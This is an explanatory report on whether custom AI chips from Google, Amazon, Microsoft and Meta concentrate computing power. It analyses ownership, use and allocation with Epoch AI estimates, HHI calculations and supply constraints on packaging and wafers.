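# Whether a Larger Share of Custom AI Chips Concentrates Computing Power in the Companies That Own Them

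## The chips, the companies and the two opposing claims

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor suited to the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American chip designer, sells most of the world's AI chips. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are among its largest customers, but all four now also design their own, and these custom chips are a growing part of the supply. *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives forecasts that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Shipments of custom chips are forecast to grow by 44.6% that year, compared with 16.1% for the kind of chip Nvidia sells.

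Some people who follow the industry expect this growth to entrench the four companies and leave AI labs without their own chips dependent on them. Others expect it to weaken Nvidia's power to decide who gets chips, and so spread computing power more widely. They disagree partly about who controls each step between a chip's design and the lab that uses it.

### What the chips do

Most of the work inside a modern AI model is matrix multiplication. The model multiplies the numbers that represent its input by large tables of stored numbers, its weights, and feeds the result into the next layer, which does the same with other weights. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes a transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a sequence of such multiplications with small operations in between. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly. Google's first AI chip ran trained models with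 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of an ordinary processor.

Nvidia's chips are GPUs, which descend from graphics processors and contain thousands of small programmable units working in parallel. Google and Amazon use a more specialised layout called a systolic array, which is a fixed grid of cells that can only multiply and add. In the usual version, the weights sit in the cells, the inputs stream across the grid, and each cell adds its product to a running sum that moves on to the next cell. The partial sums don't go back to memory along the way, which saves time and electricity. A grid on Google's seventh-generation chip has 256 by 256 cells, so it can do 65,536 multiplications at each step.

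Training and inference put different demands on a chip. Training sets the model's weights, and for the largest models it needs many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Inference uses the finished model to answer queries, and much of its time goes into moving data between the chip's computing circuits and its memory (Deutscher, 2026, *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*). A company can therefore build a chip that is good for inference but would be a poor choice for training, and several of the custom chips below are of this kind.

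Comparing quantities of different chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 GPU. Epoch divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. One of Google's seventh-generation chips counts as about 2.3 H100e. Based on published specifications, Amazon's Trainium3 would count as about 1.3 and Microsoft's Maia 200 as about 2.5. The unit leaves out memory and networking, and no chip runs at its peak all the time. According to Tom's Hardware, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's chips sustain roughly 90% of their peak on transformers, while GPUs sustain 70% to 80%. If so, an H100e of Google's chips would deliver somewhat more computing power on transformers than an H100e of Nvidia's.

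### Merchant chips and custom chips

For this question, the most important difference between AI chips is commercial. Nvidia's GPUs and those of its smaller rival AMD are merchant chips, which their designers sell to any buyer. A custom chip is one that a company designs, or has a supplier design, for its own large-scale use. The trade press often calls it a "custom ASIC" (application-specific integrated circuit). A custom chip that stays in the company's own data centers is also a captive chip, even when outsiders rent time on it.

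Custom chips are therefore not always captive, and the two categories are diverging as companies begin to offer their chips outside their own data centers. Google has begun to place its chips in other companies' data centers, and Amazon will sell Trainium3 outside its own cloud in 2027, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026).

Each of the four companies has one main family of AI chips:

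- Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) is the oldest and most mature of the four, and its eighth generation, which Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, announced for Google in April 2026, comes as one chip for training and another for inference.
- Amazon's Trainium, the work of its chip subsidiary Annapurna Labs, handles both training and inference; Trainium3 is the current version, and Amazon expects systems with Trainium4 to enter production in the second half of 2027, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*.
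- Microsoft's Maia is an inference chip, in service as the Maia 200, and Microsoft intends the line to become its primary source of inference capacity over time.
- Meta's MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) mostly runs inference for Facebook and Instagram, although Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* lists one version, the MTIA 300, for training the models that rank and recommend content.

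All four companies still buy from Nvidia. Amazon plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years. Meta relies on Nvidia's chips to train its most capable models and agreed in February 2026 to buy "millions" of them. The custom share (the fraction of all AI computing power, in H100e, that comes from custom chips) can therefore rise even as the same companies buy more merchant chips.

### From the designer to the lab

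Google decided what its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, should do and how its parts should fit together. It then worked with two design partners, Broadcom and MediaTek. Design partners are chip companies that turn a customer's design into something a factory can make, and Broadcom has been Google's on every TPU generation since 2014. Their work can cover much of a project. When Meta (2026) announced an agreement with Broadcom that begins with more than a gigawatt of MTIA chips (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), it listed chip design, packaging and networking. Broadcom and a competitor, Marvell, which has worked on both Trainium and Maia, hold about 95% of the design-partner business.

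The finished design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan makes Ironwood, as well as Nvidia's GPUs and the custom chips of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. TSMC usually also does the next step, advanced packaging, which it sells under the name CoWoS. It mounts the computing silicon and stacks of memory side by side on a shared base, close enough for data to move between them very fast. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Each Ironwood chip has 192 gigabytes of it.

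Custom and merchant chips compete most directly for packaging capacity. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware described packaging as a tighter limit on output than making the silicon itself. Nvidia had secured about 60% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, Broadcom about 15% for its customers, and AMD about 11%. TSMC was trying to raise its monthly CoWoS output from 65,000–75,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) in 2025 to 120,000–130,000 in 2026.

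A server maker then builds the packaged chips into racks. The Canadian company Celestica does this for OpenAI's chip, discussed below (Fortune, 2026). Google links up to 9,216 Ironwoods into a single system and installs them in its data centers. As the owner, Google then divides the capacity among its AI lab, Google DeepMind, products such as search and advertising, and Google Cloud, which rents it to outside customers. One of these customers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs. Anthropic trains and runs its models on these chips without owning them.

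An Nvidia GPU depends on the same foundry, packaging lines and memory makers as a captive chip, but Nvidia sells it to a cloud company, a lab or some other buyer. Nvidia therefore chooses who buys this kind of merchant chip and the buyer chooses who may use it, whereas one company makes both choices for a captive chip. Much of the argument over custom chips is about whether this helps or hurts everyone further down the supply chain.

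### Who has a cloud, a lab or both

Whether an owner has reasons to share its chips depends a good deal on what else it does. Renting out computing power earns a company money from outside labs, but running a frontier lab, which trains the most capable AI models, puts it in competition with them. Google both rents out computing power and runs a frontier lab.

| Company | Own AI chip | Cloud business | AI lab |
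|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Yes | Google DeepMind, a frontier lab |
| Amazon | Trainium | Yes | In-house, less advanced |
| Microsoft | Maia | Yes | In-house, less advanced |
| Meta | MTIA | No | In-house, more advanced than Amazon's or Microsoft's |
| Oracle | None | Yes | None |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, for inference | No | Frontier lab |
| Anthropic | None yet | No | Frontier lab |

Epoch AI ranked the in-house labs in early 2026, and the ranking could change. In December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a large model of its own with weights that anyone can download. TSMC makes custom chips for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and Broadcom helps design them for Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neither TSMC nor Broadcom has a cloud business or a frontier lab.

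The first five companies in the table are the American hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that together they own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer type of company whose main business is renting out AI chips, and the chips it rents out are Nvidia's.

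The labs have started to design chips too. In June 2026, OpenAI presented Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the chip is for inference only, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking into a chip of its own. The number of labs without their own chips may therefore be shrinking, at least for inference.

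### The entrenchment claim

Stated as premises, the case that custom chips will entrench their owners runs as follows.

- E1. A custom chip gives its owner computing power more cheaply than a merchant chip would.
- E2. Only a few firms can afford to design such chips and deploy them at scale.
- E3. Those firms keep the chips for themselves, or control the terms on which anyone else uses them.
- E4. So AI labs without comparable chips become dependent on the firms that have them.

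The owners assert E1. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that at scale he expects Trainium to save the company "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" (capital expenditure, or spending on equipment) and to make inference more profitable than it would be on other companies' chips. Supporters of E2 can point to projects that went badly. Microsoft's first Maia reportedly never ran AI services at scale, and Tesla disbanded the team behind Dojo, its own training chip, after years of work. E3 fits Maia well because it was unclear in January 2026 when Microsoft's cloud customers would be able to use the Maia 200, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026).

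E4 needs a further premise. A lab that rents from Amazon is dependent on it in a way worth worrying about only if the best deal the lab could get elsewhere is much worse. Someone could accept E1 to E3 and still reject E4 because Nvidia's chips remain on sale to everybody.

### The dispersal claim

The opposing case starts from Nvidia.

- D1. Nvidia's dominance lets it decide who gets chips, when, and on what terms.
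- D2. Custom chips give buyers an alternative to Nvidia.
- D3. The owners of custom chips sell them or rent them out widely.
- D4. So the supply of AI computing power broadens.

D1 describes allocation power. Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70% in May 2026, and Xie and colleagues say that Amazon's merchant competitors charge "huge markups", which they see as an opening for Amazon to sell chips itself. D2 matches the reasons that buyers give. Meta wants its own chips to diversify its sources, rely less on outside chipmakers and cut costs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026). Amazon's revenue commitments support D3. In the spring of 2026, the company reported more than $225 billion in commitments for Trainium from customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Uber.

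D4 also has a gap, because broader supply could mean more sellers, more buyers who can get chips, or more chips. D1 to D3 don't imply that there will be more chips. If packaging limits output, a custom chip may replace a merchant chip that TSMC would otherwise have packaged, leaving the total unchanged.

### How both could be partly true

E3 and D3 contradict each other when a chip's owner keeps it for internal use, but they can both hold when the owner rents it out. Anthropic uses more than a million Trainium2 chips and has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Both sides can accurately cite this deal. Supporters of the dispersal claim see a leading lab getting computing power on an enormous scale without going through Nvidia, while supporters of the entrenchment claim see the lab tying itself for a decade to a company that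 designs the chip, owns the data center and sets the terms.

The two claims concern different kinds of power. The dispersal claim is about a chip seller's power over the companies that buy its chips, and the entrenchment claim is about a data center owner's power over the labs that rent chips from it. Suppose a lab can rent Nvidia GPUs from any of three clouds. If one cloud raises its prices, the lab can move to another, where its software will run more or less as before, but all three clouds have to accept Nvidia's terms. If each cloud then replaces most of its GPUs with its own chip, Nvidia has less power over the clouds. But the lab has to adapt its software to whichever chip it rents, which makes leaving harder, so each cloud may have more power over the lab. If the clouds also sold their chips to independent data centers, the lab could find the same chip elsewhere, and the clouds would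 lose some of that power.

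## Three things that can be concentrated: ownership, use and allocation

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, to Anthropic. SpaceX has its own AI lab, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which competes with Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for this site and part of a second one. A count of AI chips by owner assigns the Colossus 1 GPUs to SpaceX, while a count by user assigns them to Anthropic. Neither count shows how the GPUs were allocated. Nvidia sold them to xAI when other buyers also wanted them, and SpaceX later rented them to a rival instead of keeping them for its own lab.

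A claim that computing power is becoming more concentrated could be about any of these:

- Ownership: the owner of a chip is the company that controls it as an asset and can keep it, rent it out or sell it.
- Use: the user is the company whose models train or run on the chip.
- Allocation: this is the decision about who gets a chip, or time on one, when there aren't enough for everyone.

An owner that rents out a chip chooses who uses it, but a long contract can pass part of that choice to the lab renting it. A lab that has reserved capacity for five years decides whether to use it to train a new model or to answer customers' queries, and the cloud company that owns the chips can choose another user only when the contract ends.

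### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. The series stops there because the figures for the first quarter of 2026 weren't final. In a newsletter post on the same data, Epoch AI said the share rose from about 60% to about two-thirds. The share rises in both versions, but its level is uncertain by at least a few percentage points.

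Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total. The 90% interval runs from 4.25 million to 5.85 million. TPUs account for about 3.7 million of the 5 million, and Nvidia GPUs account for the rest.

Epoch AI makes its estimates in two steps, first working out how many chips of each design exist. It divides Nvidia's AI chip revenue by estimated prices, and what Google pays Broadcom for TPUs by an estimated price per chip. For Amazon, it mainly uses a number that Amazon disclosed.

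In the second step, Epoch AI divides the chips among owners. Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch splits that half using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. For 2025, this gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta 13%, and Amazon and Google about 9% each. Epoch runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and an interval covering the middle 90% of the results.

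Company disclosures give some indication of the errors in Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, while Epoch's model estimated 2.54 million. The estimate for Amazon was much further off. In March 2026, Epoch cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking Amazon's disclosures into account. A Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100e, so the correction removed roughly 0.7 million H100e, which is more than xAI owned at the time.

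Epoch AI's dataset also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, because the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do. The headline figures exclude Nvidia chips smuggled into China, which amounted to somewhere between 0.3 million and 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025.

Companies also start running chips some months after buying them. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The ownership figures are for chips sold and the use figures are for chips in operation, so dividing one by the other gives the wrong answer.

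### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five frontier labs. They include research, training and inference.

| Lab | Use in December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
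| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The ranking of users is quite different from the ranking of owners. OpenAI, probably the largest user, owns almost no computing power. Microsoft and Amazon, the second- and third-largest owners, have no lab in the table. The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the computing power in operation if the world total was 16 million and about half if it was 12 million.

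The evidence behind the rows varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into H100e using the mix of GPUs that Nvidia had been selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. For Anthropic, the main input is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI, a competitor, had a reason to make Anthropic look small. But two Amazon sites that Anthropic uses probably held 0.5 to 0.7 million H100e of Trainium chips, and Anthropic was also renting GPUs and TPUs, so a total above 1 million is believable.

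For DeepMind, Epoch has to estimate how Google divides its own fleet, of which about 3.4 million H100e was probably in operation. Google's chief financial officer has said that around half of the company's machine-learning computing power served Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models took up 35% of the Cloud half, because Google sells access to Gemini there, and 57% of the other half. The average is 46%, or about 1.58 million H100e, but the true fraction could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. This uncertainty about allocation within Google is the main reason DeepMind's interval is so wide. Epoch estimates Meta's lab in much the same way, so an error in its ownership figures for Google or Meta also affects its estimate for that company's lab.

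These are also not necessarily the world's five largest users. If Epoch's medians are right, Meta's recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, ran on roughly 0.8 million H100e, more than SpaceXAI had.

The labs' use has grown a lot since December 2025. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with a reported $6.8 billion for cloud computing in all of 2025. The labs' ranking by use may have changed.

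### Measuring the concentration

The 71% figure is a top-five share, the sum of the shares of the five largest companies. It is easy to understand, but it would be the same if one company had 67% and four had 1% each. Economists and competition authorities therefore often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each company's percentage share and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

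A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring the market shares gives large companies extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture.

Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The Justice Department describes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated.

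The table below shows the index calculation for owners at the end of 2025, using a world total of 20 million H100e. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which draws on Epoch's data.

| Owner | Million H100e | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
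| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5 | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8 | 8 |
| All others | 4.3 | 21.5 | 0 to 91 |

The last row is a range because nobody has a full list of the remaining owners. If they are all tiny, they add almost nothing to the HHI. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so they could each be about its size at most, which would add 91. The HHI for owners is therefore between about 1,270 and 1,360, the same as for seven or eight companies of equal size. If Google's true total were at the top of its interval, the index would rise to about 1,500 or 1,600, still below 1,800.

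The index for chip designers is very different, at roughly 4,600. A market with two equal companies and a small third one might have a similar index. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, at least 65% of the total, and that share alone contributes 4,225. Google's TPUs, at just under 19%, add about 350. AMD, Amazon, Huawei and some smaller designers share the remaining 16% and together add less than 100. Even if Nvidia's share were 60%, the index would be about 4,000, more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

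This calculation includes TPUs and Trainium chips, which outside buyers couldn't purchase in 2025, so the relevant market for a company that wanted to own its chips was the merchant chip market. Without TPUs and Trainium chips, the total falls to about 15.4 million H100e, Nvidia's share rises to about 85%, and the index rises above 7,000.

So buyers of AI chips had far fewer suppliers to choose from than a comparison of owners would suggest. This gives some support to premise D1 of the dispersal claim, that Nvidia's dominance lets it decide who gets chips. But the HHI measures only size. A dominant designer that sold to anyone at a posted price would have much less allocation power than one that picked its customers, even though both would have the same HHI. The figures also add up several years of sales, so they lag behind changes in what companies buy.

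The moderate score for owners has to be read just as carefully. US agencies use the thresholds to judge mergers in markets where customers can switch between sellers, and the world's stock of AI chips isn't such a market. Meta had no cloud business, so a lab couldn't rent from it instead of Amazon, and about half of Google's capacity wasn't serving Google Cloud. An index of rentable capacity would be more useful to a lab looking to rent, and it might be higher or lower than 1,270. Calculating it would require knowing how every large owner divides its fleet between internal use and rental.

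The index for users depends almost entirely on which users are counted. Among the five labs alone, it is about 2,200, which is high mainly because so few companies are included; five equal companies would score 2,000. When all the computing power in operation worldwide (16 million H100e) is counted, the five labs contribute only about 325 to the index. The first number describes how evenly computing power is divided among the five labs, and the second reflects how much other users had.

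### A TPU that Google owns and Anthropic runs

In October 2025, Google Cloud agreed to provide Anthropic with well over a gigawatt of capacity during 2026, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars (Google Cloud, 2025). A TPU that Anthropic rents under such an agreement counts as Google's in the data on owners and as Anthropic's in the data on users, and Epoch subtracts it from what DeepMind could have used. Google allocated the chip when it signed the agreement, and after that Anthropic can mostly decide what to run on it.

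The chips that run Anthropic's Claude models for businesses buying access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds are an exception, because they are harder to classify. Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total, since Anthropic pays for the capacity. They were perhaps 10% of that total in 2025. But Anthropic may not be able to move them to research, so the cloud company may have more control over their allocation than calling Anthropic the "user" suggests. For OpenAI, Epoch leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, because OpenAI didn't pay for them. Including them could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about a quarter, so the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in the table depends partly on which chips Epoch counts.

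Anthropic could also run a TPU that it has bought. It placed $21 billion in orders with Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects those orders to supply about 600,000 chips in 2026. That would be roughly 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. The chip and the user would be the same as before, but Google would no longer own the chip or decide who gets it next.

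### A chip that a financing vehicle leases to a lab

Suppose investors set up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to borrow money, buy 100,000 GPUs and lease them to a lab for five years. The vehicle legally owns the chips, but it has no models to run and no other customers, and it can't take the chips back as long as the lab pays. AI chips probably last three to six years, so these may have little useful life left when the lease ends. Counting the vehicle as the owner would make control over computing power look more dispersed than it is. It makes more sense to treat the lab as both owner and user, at least until the lab misses a payment and the vehicle or its lenders can choose who leases the chips next.

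Epoch AI similarly aims to describe who controls the chips, so it attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria". For example, it credits xAI with all of Colossus 2, although outside investors own part of it. Meta's Hyperion data center will also have joint owners.

The same reasoning seems to apply to ordinary cloud contracts, which Epoch treats differently. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly under long-term contracts, and five years is a typical length. If a five-year lease from a vehicle makes the lab the real owner of the chips, a five-year contract with Oracle would seem to do the same. For chips already under contract, the two arrangements may not differ much. But Oracle keeps buying new chips and decides who gets them, while the vehicle makes one purchase and stops. A cloud company's power over labs therefore comes more from its future purchases and expiring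 contracts than from the chips it has already committed.

### Meta renting from a rival

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented in total, but it still signed a deal to rent computing power from Google, reportedly for $10 billion over six years. It has similar contracts with CoreWeave, Oracle and Nebius, another neocloud. In the data, Google is the owner of the capacity that Meta rents from it, and Meta is the user. Very little of Meta's rented capacity was running in December 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for the total is about 0.09 million H100e, with a 25% chance that it was zero. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026.

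Renting between large companies can also hide how much computing power a hyperscaler controls. Microsoft rents GPUs from neoclouds and rents some of them to its own customers. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. CoreWeave owns those GPUs, but Microsoft decides who uses them. As a crude upper limit, counting CoreWeave's whole fleet as Microsoft's in the owner table would raise the HHI modestly, by about 150 points, to between 1,420 and 1,510. An ownership count therefore overstates hyperscalers' control over chips they have promised to labs and understates their control over chips they rent from others.

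### How Epoch assigns custom chips

For merchant chips, Epoch had to find evidence about who bought them. For custom chips, Epoch AI used a rule: through the end of 2025, every TPU belongs to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. Together these come to about 4.6 million H100e, almost a third of what the five hyperscalers own. If one removes them from both the hyperscalers' total and the world total, the hyperscalers' share falls from 71% to about 63%. (That this equals the figure for early 2024 is a coincidence.)

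The rule that counts all TPUs and Trainiums as owned by hyperscalers is probably right for 2025. Google had always kept its TPUs, there were no known sales of Trainium to outsiders, and Anthropic's orders from Broadcom had apparently not arrived yet. But the rule causes a problem when someone uses the data as evidence for the entrenchment claim. Each H100e of TPUs or Trainiums adds a full H100e to the hyperscalers' total by definition, while each H100e of Nvidia chips adds an average of about 0.6, because hyperscalers own about 60% of those chips. A rising custom share would therefore increase the hyperscalers' measured share of ownership even if outside labs used every additional chip.

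Amazon's chips show how large the gap between ownership and use can be. Its data center campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was probably the only or main user. Epoch AI calculates that if Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's capacity, Anthropic was using about 58% of all the Trainium2 chips that Amazon had deployed. Ownership data attributes all of those chips to Amazon, but by that estimate a count by user would attribute more than half to Anthropic, which had no chip of its own at the time.

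## How a larger custom share changes who owns compute

At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers owned practically all custom chips and about three-fifths of merchant chips. Their share of all computing power is an average of these two figures, weighted by how much of each kind exists. Let T be the world's total in H100e, s the custom share, c the part of the custom chips that the hyperscalers hold, and m their part of the merchant chips. The hyperscalers then own csT of custom chips and m(1 − s)T of merchant chips. Adding these and dividing by T gives H, their share of everything:

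H = s·c + (1 − s)·m

The equation is true by definition, so it isn't evidence for either the entrenchment claim or the dispersal claim. It does show what someone must assume to conclude that more custom chips would concentrate ownership. If c and m stay fixed, each extra percentage point of custom share changes H by c − m points, so H rises if c is larger than m and falls if c is smaller.

### Checking the inputs

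Epoch AI's median estimates are about 3.7 million H100e of TPUs and 0.9 million H100e of Trainium chips, out of a total of roughly 20 million, so s is about 23%. Epoch AI's range for TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, which alone could put s anywhere from 21% to 26%. Including Meta's and Microsoft's chips would raise s slightly. Rounding s to 25%, or 5 million H100e, is accurate enough for what follows.

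Epoch AI's rule for custom chips makes c 100%. Epoch plans to revisit the rule for 2026, when Broadcom starts selling TPUs to Anthropic. Broadcom's other custom-chip customers include ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the Japanese company Fujitsu, according to Tom's Hardware. Including their chips in the data would lower c slightly.

With H at 71%, m is (0.71 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 61%. The 63% in the previous section came from subtracting 4.6 million custom H100e instead of 5 million. The hyperscalers' estimated shares of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue, including 7% to 8% for Oracle, add up to just under 60%. These companies pay less per chip than other buyers, so their share of the chips is higher than their share of revenue. This comparison mostly checks the arithmetic, since Epoch AI built the 71% from the same revenue shares.

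Recent sales suggest a lower m. Nvidia told investors that hyperscalers made up "slightly over 50%" of its data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and Epoch AI uses 53% for that quarter.

### Raising the custom share to 45%

Forecasts of the custom share range from 27.8% of AI servers in 2026 to around half of AI chips in 2028. The higher figure assumes that Google will by then build more chips than Nvidia sells, as an analyst suggests in Shilov's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (2026). A custom share of 45% is toward the upper end of that range. Its effect on ownership would depend on who holds the custom chips and what the hyperscalers do with their Nvidia orders.

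| Case | s | c | m | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 25% | 100% | 61% | 71% |
| All custom chips stay captive | 45% | 100% | 61% | 79% |
| Outsiders hold half of the custom chips | 45% | 50% | 61% | 56% |
| Custom chips replace the hyperscalers' own Nvidia purchases | 45% | 100% | 47% | 71% |

At the end of 2025, the hyperscalers had 14.2 million of the world's 20 million H100e, and everyone else had 5.8 million. If the total stays the same and all custom chips stay captive, the hyperscalers would own all 9 million H100e of custom chips and 61% of the 11 million H100e of merchant chips, or about 15.7 million H100e in total. Everyone else would have about 4.3 million.

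The replacement case has the same number of captive chips but leaves everyone else's holdings unchanged. The hyperscalers replace 4 million H100e of Nvidia chips with 4 million of their own, so they still have 14.2 million. Their share of merchant chips, m, falls to 47% because they buy fewer of them. H therefore differs by eight points between the two cases, even though the custom share is the same and every custom chip is captive in both. If m settled at 53%, the hyperscalers' share of recent sales, H would be about 74%, roughly midway between the two cases.

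For outsiders to hold half of all custom chips, they would have to get more than half of the new ones, because the hyperscalers already own the first 5 million H100e. Suppose the world's stock doubles to 40 million H100e and 18 million of that is custom. Outsiders would need 9 million of the 13 million H100e of new custom chips, or about 70%. If they got half of the new ones, H would be about 62%.

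The hyperscalers' share of all compute (H) can fall even while their share of custom chips (c) is above their share of merchant chips (m). A larger custom share (s) raises H if c stays steady and above m, but sales to outsiders would bring c down from 100%, which by itself lowers H. With s at 45% and m at 61%, H stays at 71% if c is 83%. Outsiders would therefore need to own only about a sixth of all custom chips to cancel out the effect of the larger custom share.

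These results depend little on the starting point. Using the two-thirds figure from Epoch AI's newsletter instead of 71% lowers each H in the table by three or four points and does not change their order.

H misses sales between two of the five companies. If Google sells a TPU to Meta or Oracle, H stays the same, but the sale could matter a good deal to a lab looking for capacity. Oracle has a cloud business and no lab, so it has fewer reasons than Google to keep the chip from a competitor of DeepMind. Meta does have a lab, but it has no cloud business.

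### Two ways to reach 79%

The calculations so far kept the total fixed, so every custom chip replaced a merchant chip. If Nvidia and AMD instead still make all 15 million merchant H100e and custom chips are added to that total, a 45% custom share means 12.3 million custom H100e and a world total of 27.3 million. If the custom chips are all captive, H is again 79%, but everyone else still has 5.8 million H100e.

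If the total is fixed, the same rise in H leaves everyone else with about 1.5 million fewer H100e, a loss of roughly a quarter. A neocloud or a university can't tell from H which case applies to it. It would need to know whether the factories could have made the custom chips without making fewer Nvidia chips.

C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, has said he doesn't mind whether Nvidia or custom chips win, because TSMC makes both, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Rising ASIC coalition' seeks to jettison Nvidia*. But the two kinds of chip share factories, and those factories are full.

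### Wafers

In 2025, the shortage was in packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of the advanced wafers for computing circuits. Phones and PCs used most of the other wafers. An AI chip designer that wanted more wafers could in principle outbid a phone maker, but for packaging there were almost no buyers outside the AI industry to outbid.

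This changed when the designers moved to the same manufacturing process. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 used TSMC's 5-nanometer family. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses the newer 3-nanometer family, as do Ironwood and Trainium3. Chiam, Xie and Wang's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, called 3-nanometer wafers one of the biggest limits on AI computing power, if not the biggest. They expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC can't add capacity quickly because it first has to build cleanrooms for the machines. They argued that for about two years, a company that gets more wafers will be taking them from another customer.

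For now, the wafers for more AI chips can come from those meant for phones. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers intended for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 0.7 million extra Rubins or 1.5 million extra Ironwoods. A Rubin is much more powerful than an Ironwood, so these counts are a poor guide to which choice would produce more computing power. Either choice would add to the total supply of AI chips, provided that memory and packaging were also available.

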